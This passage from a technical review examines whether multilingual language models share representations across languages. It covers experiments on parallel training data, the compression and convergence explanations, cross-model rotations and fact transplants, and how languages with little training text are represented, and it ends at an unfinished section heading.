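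The last row of the table comes from a steering test. While a model continued an English story, the researchers added the average difference between Finnish and English vectors to every layer. If languages share a space, this should change the language but not the content. All four models switched to nearly flawless Finnish. Another language model rated how well each continuation fitted the story on a scale from 1 to 4. The table shows how much lower these ratings were than the ratings for unsteered continuations of a Finnish version of the story. The drop was practically the same with 0% and 5% parallel data.

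Parallel data may have helped early in training. In the first 20,000 steps (about 42 billion tokens), the 5% model lost the least coherence when steered and the 0% model the most. PWCCA showed no such difference at early checkpoints, so the evidence is slight. An early benefit would fit the results of *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026), in which Rooryck, Cai and colleagues trained small models on only 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. Adding synthetic code-switching aligned the representations of translated text, especially across scripts, and the alignment persisted through later training on single-language documents. Bilingual text might therefore speed up an alignment that larger amounts of ordinary text would produce anyway.

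Leino and Tiedemann tested only one language pair, English and Finnish. They chose Finnish because its grammar is very different from that of English, and they argue that closer languages should give the same result. This seems reasonable for languages with the same alphabet and plenty of text, but Finnish had about 40 billion tokens in this study, far more than a low-resource language would have. They also didn't test shares of translated text above 5%, because few languages have enough translations for that.

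Leino and Tiedemann point out that the 0% model may have read some parallel text on ordinary web pages. Shao and colleagues removed such pages and sentences still stayed aligned, which makes this explanation of the result less likely. They also found a change in how precisely their models matched single words. The Finnish experiment could have missed such a change because Leino and Tiedemann averaged vectors and neuron activity over whole sentences.

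### Translations side by side or shuffled apart

An earlier experiment with a similar design tested translation, which the Finnish one did not. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on up to 167 billion tokens, mostly English, including 4.5 billion tokens of Chinese–English and Indonesian–English sentence pairs. They trained one model with each sentence next to its translation, and another with the English sentences shuffled so that each Chinese or Indonesian sentence came before a random English one.

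Translation was much better when the training data placed each text next to its translation. From English to Indonesian, the model trained on adjacent pairs scored 21.95 BLEU and the one trained on shuffled pairs scored 1.98. From English to Chinese, the scores were 12.08 and 1.01. The shuffled model did no better in these directions than a model trained without the parallel data. Good translation therefore requires the two versions to appear together in training, as the attention argument predicts, rather than just somewhere in the data.

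Qorib and colleagues got the best translations when they put the pairs of translated text at the end of training. When they put them at the beginning, the model lost its ability to translate once the pairs ran out.

On commonsense questions, the model trained with adjacent pairs also did better than the shuffled one in English and Indonesian, and about equally well in Chinese. The gain in English was only 0.7 points (51.3% against 50.6%), and the researchers trained each model only once, so this is weak evidence that parallel data may help with more than translation.

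### Joining each document to its translation

Machine translation can now supply parallel data for an entire training corpus. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (October 2026), Huang, Lu and colleagues tested how best to arrange this data. They used English web documents with machine translations into French or Swahili, about 150 billion tokens per language. For each language pair, they trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models for about 200 billion tokens. One was trained on documents and translations separately, in random order. For the other, they joined each document to its translation and alternated which language came first.

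Joining the documents gave no consistent benefit. The two English–French models never differed by more than 1.64 points in average accuracy on language understanding tests. Translation scores for the model with joined documents were erratic, falling to 0.24 BLEU after 80 billion tokens. At the end of training, that model scored 12.74 BLEU points lower than the other.

The results improved when Huang and colleagues switched methods partway. The table compares models after 120 billion tokens, with the switch after 100 billion.

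| How documents were arranged | English–French accuracy | English–French BLEU | English–Swahili accuracy | English–Swahili BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 47.74% | 19.25 | 49.38% | 9.07 |
| Joined | 46.18% | 14.23 | 48.07% | 12.28 |
| Joined, then separate | 47.79% | 34.03 | 50.11% | 13.18 |
| Separate, then joined | 47.59% | 22.34 | 50.11% | 1.54 |

Training first on joined documents and then on separate ones gave the best translation in both language pairs. Its advantage in English–French understanding was tiny at this point, but 0.9 points after 80 billion tokens and 0.4 after 180 billion. In Swahili alone, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.7%.

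Huang and colleagues explain this as a mismatch of context. A model trained on joined documents often has a translation available when it predicts the next word, but a normal test question comes in one language. A final period of ordinary training lets the model adapt. To test the explanation, they measured how well each model predicted sentences from news articles, with and without a passage in the other language before them:

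benefit of translation = loss after an unrelated passage − loss after the translated passage

For French sentences, the benefit was 0.345 bits per byte with separate documents and 0.458 with joined documents. But the model trained on joined documents was worse at predicting French without any English before it. Switching it to separate documents fixed this weakness and left the benefit at 0.443.

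In the middle third of the layers, they also blocked attention from the later target sentences to their translations. For French targets, this raised the loss by 0.40 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) in the model trained on separate documents, and by 0.62 to 0.73 in the models trained on joined ones. A model therefore learns to use attention across languages from joined documents, but it can also learn much of this without them.

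The gains from switching may be partly due to a different training schedule. In the second stage, Huang and colleagues restarted the learning rate and then gradually lowered it, while the models that never switched kept a constant rate. Lowering the rate near the end of training usually improves a model by itself, and both orders of switching improved prediction within a single language. The schedule could therefore explain the small gains in understanding, but not why one order translated so much better than the other, since both used the same schedule. Continuing to train a model on separate documents with the new schedule would have shown how much of the gains came from the schedule alone.

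Huang and colleagues did not compare the models' representations directly, so their results don't show whether joined documents bring the representations of different languages closer together. Because both models in each pair trained on a corpus made up entirely of documents and their translations, the experiment tests how those texts are arranged and can't show what a model would learn without translations.

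### Which abilities depend on parallel data

Translation depends on parallel data, but a low BLEU score doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents the languages separately. Qorib and colleagues trained one model on pairs that always went from English to Indonesian. It reached 44.19 BLEU in that direction but 0.07 in reverse, which was worse than a model trained without parallel data. Its accuracy on Indonesian commonsense questions was 55.3%, close to the 56.1% of a model trained in every direction. So it understood Indonesian and could write English, but had not learned to translate from Indonesian to English on request. The wording of the prompt also affects BLEU scores. One of Huang and colleagues' models scored 9.42 from English to French when the prompt labelled the text "English" and 40.90 when it used "English phrase".

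Parallel data also helps models match words precisely and may slightly help them answer questions across languages. It has little effect on the alignment of whole sentences or on understanding within one language, at least in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters trained on at least 100 billion tokens.

Recalling a fact in a language other than the one it was learned in is a different problem, and bilingual training signals have so far done little to solve it. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text of English–Arabic models, each a controlled number of times in each language. They then measured

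transfer from Arabic to English = 100 × (English accuracy gained per reading in Arabic) / (English accuracy gained per reading in English)

and averaged this with transfer in the other direction. A score of 100% would mean that it makes no difference which language a fact appears in. The score was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. In the smaller model, replacing random words with their translations raised it only to 2.2%. An extra training objective that directly pushed the vectors of parallel passages together raised it to 2.5%.

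Translating all the Arabic text into English word by word, in the Arabic word order, worked better and gave a score of 12.6%. When Gaber and colleagues shuffled the dictionary so that the words no longer matched in meaning, the score fell to 3.0%. Using the same tokens for the same meanings therefore helped more than training the model to align translated passages, though most of the value of reading a fact in the other language was still lost. The researchers did not test simply placing documents next to their translations, so that method might still help with facts.

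## Why sharing arises without translations: compression and convergence, 2025–2026

Models develop a shared space even when their training text contains few translations, so something other than translations must produce it. Researchers have proposed two explanations. The compression explanation is that a model uses the same parameters for many languages because this takes less capacity than duplicating them, which is the capacity argument from the early BERT experiments. The convergence explanation is that languages describe the same world, so any model that predicts text well ends up with much the same structure, whatever its language. Experiments support both, but those for convergence mostly compare separate models, and similarity between separate models doesn't show that a single multilingual model reuses anything across languages.

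### What each explanation predicts

The convergence idea comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which is mainly about images and text. Using captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they tested whether the captions a language model represents as similar belong to the pictures a vision model represents as similar. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its similarities matched those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues suggest that all these networks are approaching one statistical model of reality. On this view, French and English text both reflect that same reality.

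They give two reasons that concern scale and data. First, a larger model can represent more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them, while two small models may learn different approximations. Second, fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so varied training leaves less room for models to differ.

| Change | Compression | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
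| Larger model, same text | Less sharing | More similar structure |
| More text, same model | More sharing | More similar structure |
| More languages in one model | More sharing | Perhaps more similar structure |
| A separate model for each language | No reason for similarity | Similar structure |

More text should increase sharing under either explanation, so varying the amount of text can't distinguish between them. Varying model size could, but the evidence from released models is mixed. Anthropic's larger model shared more features across languages, while the larger Gemma and Qwen models worked more in the language of the prompt.

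### Following neurons through pretraining

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) make the most detailed case for compression in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*. They argue that a model first learns each language separately, then merges what it has learned when it runs short of capacity. They examined training checkpoints of BLOOM with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. They also trained their own model of about 257 million parameters on equal amounts of data from 16 languages, saving checkpoints much more often than BLOOM's.

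They first trained a classifier at each layer to identify the language from the vector of one randomly chosen token. After 1,000 training steps of the smaller BLOOM model, the classifiers were highly accurate at every layer. By step 400,000, accuracy had fallen to 57% at the first layer. Across the later layers, it rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then recovered towards the output. This is suggestive, but the classifiers had only 80 training sentences per language, so the lower scores may only mean that information about the language had become harder to extract.

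The study of neurons is more direct. It works like this:

1. Choose a concept, such as "earthquake", and collect 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't.
2. Translate all of them by machine into the other languages.
3. For each language, score every feed-forward neuron by how well its activity picks out the sentences with the concept.
4. Keep the 500 best neurons for each language and count how many are on both lists.

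overlap = (neurons on both lists) / 500

Riemenschneider and Frank did this for 200 concepts in the smaller BLOOM model. By the end of training, two languages shared on average about a sixth of the 500 neurons listed for each, or roughly 83. The model has around 100,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random lists of 500 would share only two or three. The overlap was greatest in layers 10 to 17 of 24.

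Agreement between languages rose mostly early in training, from weak at step 1,000 to much stronger by step 100,000, and barely changed afterward. The timing is imprecise because the main comparison had no usable BLOOM checkpoint between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Languages with the same script agreed more, but so did the Dravidian languages of southern India (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), which each have their own script.

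The researchers then took the 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish, fixed each at its typical activity on sentences with that concept, and let the model write freely from a start marker. With the "earthquake" neurons fixed, the model wrote in Spanish about tremors at step 10,000, but in English about earthquakes in Japan at step 400,000. Across all 200 concepts, the output from Spanish neurons went from mainly Spanish to mainly English. Neurons found with Swahili text did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint.

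So, late in training, these neurons represent the concept without determining the output language. The model may switch to English because English is its default and the prompt didn't indicate a language.

These results don't really show that a shortage of capacity was the cause. The neurons became more alike during training, as compression predicts, but that could also happen without a shortage if a model learns spelling and local word order first and more abstract patterns later. A better test would compare model sizes, because if limited capacity were forcing the languages together, a larger model should share less or start sharing later. Riemenschneider and Frank found the same trends in the BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters, which is almost 13 times the size of the smaller one and was trained on the same data. They didn't test whether the larger model shared less or started later,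 and they used only 100 concepts for it, but nothing in their results suggests that it did.

### When a cheaper solution exists and training misses it

Howe and Wingate (2026) tested the compression explanation harder in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. They split English web text at random among up to eight copies of English, made by shifting the token numbers, as Dufter and Schütze had done for Fake-English. A model that used the equivalence between the copies could learn English once instead of once per copy.

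They trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, on 131 billion tokens. This was at least six times the usual recommendation for the largest model and thousands of times that for the smallest. Training on so much text should have favoured sharing representations across copies in the small models, to save capacity, but they didn't share them. With eight copies, a model of 41.9 million parameters needed 5.0 times as many steps to reach a given loss as one trained on ordinary English. For a model of 14.7 million parameters, the final loss was 0.15 nats per token higher than the single-language model's with two copies and 0.31 nats higher with four.

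The penalty disappeared when Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens the same starting vectors, even though the vectors could drift apart freely afterwards. So a solution that used less capacity existed, but ordinary training from random starting vectors didn't find it. The penalty also disappeared when the second "language" was random noise, which suggests that learning real structure twice uses up the capacity.

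In most conditions, adding translations to the training data did not reduce the penalty, even though the models learned to translate between copies almost perfectly. The penalty shrank only with many copies and a great deal of translated text. With eight copies, the model of about a billion parameters improved only when half of its training data was translated pairs. A training objective that directly made the representations of matching passages more similar removed more than 80% of the penalty with six or eight copies, about a quarter with four, and none with two.

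That pattern fits a weaker version of compression, in which the capacity taken up by duplication matters only once the model has a link between the languages to exploit. Eight copies take up more capacity than two. But the amount of translated text needed with eight copies was about the same in the 14.7-million-parameter model as in the billion-parameter one, which is odd if capacity determines that amount.

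The setup also makes sharing harder than real multilingual training does, because the copies shared nothing, whereas French and English share names, numerals and punctuation. Howe and Wingate used a low learning rate, which may have kept the models near their starting solution. Their small test on real languages, with 767 million tokens each of English and Chinese Wikipedia, gave a similar result. Joint models of 87 to 620 million parameters predicted English only slightly better than models in which the two languages had entirely separate vocabularies. However, results from von Rad and colleagues showed that loss is weak evidence about sharing.

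Limited capacity is therefore not enough to make a model share representations across languages. It may still help, but something else has to make shared representations easy to find.

### Separate models for separate languages

Convergence could make sharing easier, because a joint model has much less to reconcile if two languages lead independent models to similar structures. In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested this with models trained separately, each with its own vocabulary, parameters and training texts. The texts were not paired across languages. Most of the models came from Goldfish, a collection of small monolingual models for 350 languages.

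The main comparison covered all 36 pairs of nine languages: English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese. The researchers gave each model the same sentences in its own language and compared the two sets of vectors with CKA. They then shuffled the sentences in one language, so that each English sentence was paired with a random German one, for example, and recalculated CKA. On FLORES-200, with vectors averaged so that later tokens counted more, CKA for the last layers was 0.78 with true translations and 0.17 after shuffling. For single words matched across translations, the corresponding averages over four test sets were 0.36 and 0.03.

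Sentence scores were nearly as high at the input as in the later layers. At the input, a sentence's vector is just an average of its word vectors, so part of the similarity must come from which words tend to occur together rather than from anything the layers compute.

Models of related languages were more similar, with English–German scoring 0.82 and Chinese–Arabic 0.64. Across the 36 pairs, difference in grammar was the best predictor of the score (rank correlation of −0.64). Models that predicted their own language better also matched other models better (correlation of −0.43 between loss and similarity).

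The English model also matched models of four languages that usually count as low-resource. These are the scores in the middle layer:

| Language paired with English | True translations | Shuffled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Northern Uzbek | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Amharic | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The Amharic score is as good as the others only before the baseline is subtracted. All four models had 1,000 MB of text, as much as the English one, so the table gives some evidence about kinds of language but little about the effects of scarce data. The Swahili text was also about 1.5% English, or some 15 MB, which is three times the size of the smallest training set in the study. For the nine main languages, English made up at most 0.1% of the text, too little to explain the results.

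### More data, but not clearly more parameters

Zhou and colleagues compared Goldfish models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 MB of text. Similarity between languages rose with each increase, while the shuffled scores stayed low.

They also report that similarity grows with model size, but their design can't establish this because size never changes without data changing too. The models trained on 5 and 10 MB have 39 million parameters, and those trained on 100 and 1,000 MB have 125 million. Only the steps from 5 to 10 MB and from 100 to 1,000 MB isolate the effect of data. Five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups, for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, had an average similarity of 0.71, against a shuffled baseline of 0.18. That average is no higher than for the much smaller Goldfish models, but the five models differ in architecture and training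 method, which could easily hide an effect of size.

CKA is a poor tool for this question. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that it gives unrelated representations a positive score, which grows as the vectors gain dimensions relative to the number of test sentences. Reporting only the best match among many pairs of layers further inflates the scores of deep models. The paper corrects for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which items are paired, treating a score near the top of the shuffled range as zero, and rescaling higher scores. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence between larger vision and language models vanished from CKA and similar measures, but agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained.

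Zhou and colleagues used a single shuffle, which is a simpler version of this safeguard. It makes chance an unlikely explanation for a gap as large as the one between 0.78 and 0.17, but it can't fully correct a trend across models of different widths. Their other experiments don't depend on CKA.

### One rotation from English to German

CKA can show that two sets of vectors have the same shape, but not how to turn one into the other. Suppose an English model represents three sentences as (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a German model represents their translations as (0, 2), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each sentence has different coordinates from its translation, but rotating the English vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise makes them match the German ones.

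With 768 dimensions the principle is the same. If the rows of X are English sentence vectors and the rows of Y are the German ones, the task is to find

W = the matrix that makes ‖XW − Y‖² smallest, subject to WᵀW = I

Under the condition WᵀW = I, W can rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them. Finding the best W under this condition is called the Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. The singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ only stretches. The solution omits Σ, giving W = UVᵀ.

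Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotation W at each layer on about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair and tested it on about 1,000 others. At the last layer, the vector nearest to a rotated sentence vector was that of its translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. Accuracy was higher in the middle layers, with 98% for English to French at layer 8 and 92% for English to Arabic.

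More flexible maps retrieved translations less accurately than rotation. A map that could also stretch and shift the vectors came closer to the German vectors on average, but found the right translation only 81.4% of the time, and a small neural network did about the same. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rotation works better because it preserves every angle, and retrieval depends on angles. Wu and colleagues had aligned separate BERT models in 2019, so the new finding is mainly that alignment also works for models that predict the next token, and for languages as far apart as English and Arabic.

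### Moving a fact between models

Their third result is the most interesting because it tests whether one model can use a representation from the other. The English model reads "The capital of France is" and the German model reads the same sentence in German about another country, such as Italy. The researchers rotate the English vector at "France" and substitute it for the German vector at "Italien", from an early layer through the last. They then check whether this makes the German model more likely to predict "Paris".

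The researchers reused the rotation from the sentence experiment without further fitting. It raised the probability of the new capital in 66–85% of cases across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, with German at 85%. Vectors taken from the receiving model itself, which need no rotation, raised it in 76–98% of cases. Random vectors with realistic statistics did so in about 50% of cases, and unrotated English vectors in fewer. For each language, the researchers picked a starting layer that gave good results, so these figures are somewhat inflated.

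They also fixed the starting layer and tried seven kinds of fact between English and German. These are the four with enough examples for a clear answer:

| Fact | Vector from the German model | Rotated English vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City to country | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country to continent | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark to city | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |

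The continent row shows why the random vector is the right comparison. A random vector scored only 5.3% there, so 53.3% is well above chance, although it would look like chance against a fixed 50% baseline.

Zhou and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as flipping the German model's prediction, because their score counts any rise in the probability of "Paris", even when "Rom" remains more likely. Still, a rotation fitted on whole sentences carries usable information about a single country into a model that has never been trained on English. That is hard to explain unless the two models arrange such facts similarly.

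### The same shape is not the same features

None of this shows that a joint model shares representations across languages. Two independent models can't use the same neurons, and the rotation that aligned them had to be derived from translated sentences. A joint model could contain a separate structure for each language, with the same shape but different directions, and reuse no features between them.

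Doshi, Zhou and colleagues produced almost exactly this in *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (October 2026). They invented pairs of languages in which every sentence is generated from a tree. The upper branches represent meaning and follow the same rules in both languages. The lower branches represent words and local grammar, and each language has its own rules and symbols for them. A translation keeps the upper branches and regenerates the lower ones in the other language. They then trained small 8-layer transformers to predict the next token.

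Translations had similar neighbourhoods in the middle layers, whether one model had learned both languages or two models had learned one each. The neighbourhoods were more similar when the languages shared more of the tree and when there was more training text. This is because a model learns the rules from the bottom up. With little text it knows only the lower, language-specific rules, and similarity appears once it learns the rules the languages share. That would also produce the time course from Heidelberg, even if the model had no shortage of capacity.

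To test for shared directions, Doshi and colleagues trained a classifier to read a symbol in the common part of the tree from vectors for one language, then tried it on the other. When no training sentence mixed the languages, the classifier largely failed, however much text the model had. The joint model had arranged both languages alike without using the same directions for both. Mixing languages within sentences fixed this, but the model needed more text when there was less mixing. Cutting the rate of mixing to a tenth required about ten times as many sentences.

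Models trained on real languages seem to need less help to align them. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues and of Leino and Tiedemann, sentences aligned without any rotation even when the models were trained on little or no bilingual text. This is most likely because real languages are never fully separate. Names and numbers that appear in both languages could act as the anchors that Pires and colleagues proposed, and if the two structures already have the same shape, a modest number of anchors may be enough to align them. The invented languages had no such anchors, and neither did the copies of English that Howe and Wingate used.

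This is hard to reconcile with the Fake-English experiments, in which BERT transferred well without such anchors. But BERT's training also replaced words with random ones, which gave it another way to link the languages. Models that predict the next token may depend more on shared words, though this is still a guess.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The research lacks a comparison of joint and separate models at several sizes, with the text held constant. For example, one could train an English model, a Turkish model and a joint model at each size from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, using the same documents and the same vocabulary. Howe and Wingate add a useful fourth run, a joint model whose languages have completely separate vocabularies, to show what little or no sharing looks like.

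Three measurements would matter:

- how well a rotation maps the separate English model onto the separate Turkish one;
- whether, inside the joint model, a classifier or a transplanted vector from English works in Turkish with no rotation;
- how much worse the joint model predicts each language than the separate models do, which shows how short of room it is.

If compression drives sharing, direct transfer inside the joint model should weaken as the model grows and the penalty for holding two languages disappears, even if the separate models become more alike. If sharing instead arises because convergence makes shared representations easier to learn, direct transfer should hold steady or improve. The most informative test would be a joint model large enough to predict both languages as well as the separate models do. If it still used the same directions for both languages, limited capacity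 could not explain the continued sharing.

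## Languages with little training data, 2025–2026

Separately trained models of Swahili and Tagalog can resemble an English model in structure, but each of those models was trained on a gigabyte of text in its own language. In a multilingual model, a low-resource language makes up a tiny share of the training text and relies on parameters shaped mostly by other languages. Such languages are usually the worst aligned in released models, and comparisons of models from 1 to 14 billion parameters give little sign that scale alone brings them into the shared space. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from scarce data, because models also tend to break the words of these languages into many fragments, and a few of the languages are the only ones in the comparison to use their script.

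### How often a model can match translations

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 35 languages. For each of the 1,190 ordered language pairs, they measured how often a sentence's representation was closest to that of its translation. Even in the middle layers, where accuracy peaked, the average was below 50%. Low-resource languages reached less than half that average, and many scored zero in Qwen 2.5.

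MEXA, a score that Kargaran and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar test to English and one other language:

MEXA = (pairs more similar than every mismatched pair containing either sentence) / (all pairs)

With 1,000 translated pairs, each pair is compared with 1,998 mismatched ones, so it would rarely be the most similar by chance. Ravisankar and colleagues report that languages with higher MEXA scores also tend to have higher task accuracy. Using related measures on three language tests, they found that Spanish and German were better aligned with English than Hindi and Thai were. Hindi and Thai also use different scripts from English, and Hindi is only distantly related to it while Thai is unrelated, so the ranking alone doesn't show how much scarce training data matters.

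### High cosines for languages the model can barely read

*Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, June 2026) shows that raw cosine similarity can be a very misleading measure of shared representations. The study compared English with four well-resourced languages (German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian) and three low-resource ones: Aranese, a variety of Occitan from the Pyrenees; Guarani, from Paraguay; and Jinghpaw, from northern Myanmar. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the cosine similarity with English was close to 0.9 for all seven.

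Yet Gemma could barely translate Jinghpaw into English, scoring 1.2 BLEU, compared with 3.9 from Guarani and 35.4 from German. Random sentence pairs can also have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so without a baseline from unrelated sentences, that value is no evidence that Gemma represents Jinghpaw in the same space as other languages.

Sakajo and colleagues also compared how a model arranges the tokens within each sentence:

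1. At a given layer, link the tokens of a sentence into a tree, favouring links between tokens with nearby vectors.
2. Do the same for the translation.
3. Count the insertions and deletions needed to turn one tree into the other, ignoring which token is which.
4. Divide by the number of tokens in the longer sentence.

By this measure, the four well-resourced languages were about equally close to English in Gemma and Qwen, despite their different scripts and grammar. The three low-resource languages were further away, with Aranese the nearest and Jinghpaw the furthest. The larger Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B had much the same pattern. In Olmo 3 7B, which was trained mostly on English text, all seven languages were about equally far from English.

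The number of tokens may explain much of this. If an English sentence has 30 tokens and its Jinghpaw translation has 60, turning one tree into the other takes at least 30 insertions, so the distance can't fall below 0.5 whatever the vectors are. In the multilingual models, the low-resource sentences had more tokens than the others. Models in the same family generally use the same vocabulary, so this minimum distance would stay the same as the model grew. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that scale doesn't help.

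Sakajo and colleagues attribute the better result for Aranese to its similarity to English. Aranese is also close to French, Spanish and Catalan, which have far more text, and this seems at least as likely a reason. Gemma translated Aranese into English with a score of 16.4, so a language with very little text can evidently benefit from a related language that has much more.

### Arabic and Hindi features in BLOOM

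Feature overlap gives more direct evidence of what a model reuses. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied a BLOOM model with about 1 billion parameters after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. To follow the same features through training, they used a crosscoder, a dictionary of 16,384 features shared across several snapshots of the model and trained on its middle layer.

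Their task was subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "is" over "are" after "the farmer". For each language, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They kept the ten features with the largest effect and counted how many of them two languages had in common.

After 6 billion training tokens, many features were specific to one language, such as one that responded to main verbs only in English. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, feature overlap fell slightly by 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion, although accuracy hardly changed in between. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features, and most of those Hindi shared were low-level, such as features for punctuation and parentheses. But a feature for the concept of a boss or chief responded to Hindi as well as to four European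 languages.

Among the ten most common languages in BLOOM's training data, English makes up about 35% of the text, Portuguese 6%, Arabic 5% and Hindi 2%. Portuguese has only slightly more text than Arabic but belongs to the group that shares the most, so the amount of text can't be the main reason those two differ. Portuguese uses the same alphabet as English and French, and its grammar is close to that of French and Spanish. Hindi may share less partly because its grammar requires different features. A Hindi verb can agree with the object instead of the subject, depending on aspect, and Bayazit and colleagues found that the influential Hindi features held more information about both.

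The crosscoder may also have understated Hindi's share. Its training text had the same language proportions as BLOOM's, so only about 2% was Hindi, and it had few examples from which to learn Hindi features. By the last snapshot, 2% of BLOOM's training amounts to nearly 7 billion tokens, far more than most African languages have.

### Crowded vectors in 30 languages

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, August 2026) is the broadest comparison of languages by amount of text. It covers 30 languages in nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The languages range from English, with over 200 billion characters in the public web corpus MADLAD-400, to Wolof and Ewe, with under 100 million. The corpus stands in for the models' training data, which their developers haven't disclosed.

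For each language and layer, the average cosine over 1,000 random pairs of token vectors showed how closely the vectors crowded together, with a higher average meaning more crowding. In the last layer of every model, languages with less training text tended to be more crowded. They were also less isotropic, meaning their vectors varied mostly along a few directions. Crowding in the last layer could make it harder for a model to tell one possible next word from another.

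The average cosine between a language's word vectors measures how similar their directions are, not whether they line up with English. Suppose the English vectors for three words point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and the vectors for their Zulu translations point at 50, 60 and 70. The average cosine is 0.17 in English and 0.97 in Zulu, yet the nearest Zulu vector to each English word is its translation. If the first and last Zulu words swapped places, the Zulu average would stay the same, but two of the three nearest vectors would no longer be the correct translations.

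The table shows the rank correlation between a language's amount of text and its average cosine. A strong negative value means that languages with less text strongly tend to have more crowded representations. The other columns give average scores in ten African languages on tests of inference, knowledge and mathematics.

| Model | Correlation, halfway through | Correlation, last layer | Original score | After continued pretraining | With a penalty for crowding |
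|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.89 | −0.88 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.89 | −0.90 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.93 | −0.95 | 23.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.85 | −0.73 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.91 | −0.74 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.89 | −0.58 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.47 | −0.42 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.75 | −0.40 | 24.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 |
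| Gemma 3 12B | −0.71 | −0.25 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 36.4 |

Model size has no consistent effect. In the last layer, the correlation gets stronger with size in Llama and weaker in Qwen and Gemma. In Qwen, however, the correlation between isotropy and the amount of text rises from 0.48 in the smallest model to 0.70 in the largest. Differences between families are larger than differences between sizes, and Meyer and Buys point out that the order from Llama to Qwen to Gemma matches how well the families handle many languages. The largest Gemma's last-layer correlation of −0.25 could easily be chance with 30 languages, so that layer may have no such pattern.

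Scale looks somewhat more helpful in the test scores. Gemma's average rises from 20.2 to 33.0 between 1 and 12 billion parameters, while Llama's rises by only 2.6 points between 1 and 8 billion. Google trained the largest of these Gemma models on 12 trillion tokens and the smallest on 2 trillion, so the extra text may explain as much of the gain as the extra parameters. Extra parameters don't help every language much, as Lim and colleagues found with Yoruba.

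Amharic didn't fit the pattern. It has a moderate amount of text, but at every stage its vectors differed from those of languages with similar amounts. It was the only one of the 30 languages not written in the Latin alphabet, and it shared no tokens with the rest. The link between crowding and scarcity holds among the other 29 languages, which all use the Latin alphabet, so script can't explain it there. Amharic alone can't show how models treat languages with little training data in other scripts.

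### Spreading the vectors out

If crowding were what held these languages back, reducing it should help. Meyer and Buys continued the pretraining of all nine models on each of ten African languages, with and without a penalty:

loss = prediction error + average cosine between token vectors in the last layer

The penalty changed the vectors substantially but barely affected the scores. In Qwen3 8B, it lowered the average cosine by 0.69, whereas ordinary continued pretraining lowered it by 0.004. The score was 25.3 with the penalty and 25.2 without it. The largest gain in the score was 0.4 points, in Gemma 3 4B. Some individual tests improved more. For example, Gemma 3 12B went from 15.6% to 16.5% in mathematics when the prompt contained no examples. A second penalty, which made the vectors more isotropic, was no better than ordinary continued pretraining in most models.

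Ordinary continued pretraining improved Gemma 3 12B's score by 3.3 points, the largest gain of any model, even though its last-layer vectors became slightly more crowded. This is a further reason to doubt that crowding is the main problem. Crowding looks more like a by-product of having little text than a cause of poor performance.

The benefit of the added text itself did depend on model size. It was 0.5 points or less in every model up to 3 billion parameters, but 1.9 points in the largest Llama and 3.3 in the largest Gemma. Qwen hardly gained at any size. Many of the smaller models scored close to chance on the inference and knowledge tests, so an improvement in their representations would be hard to detect from those scores.

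### Where processing fails in Arabic, Chinese and German

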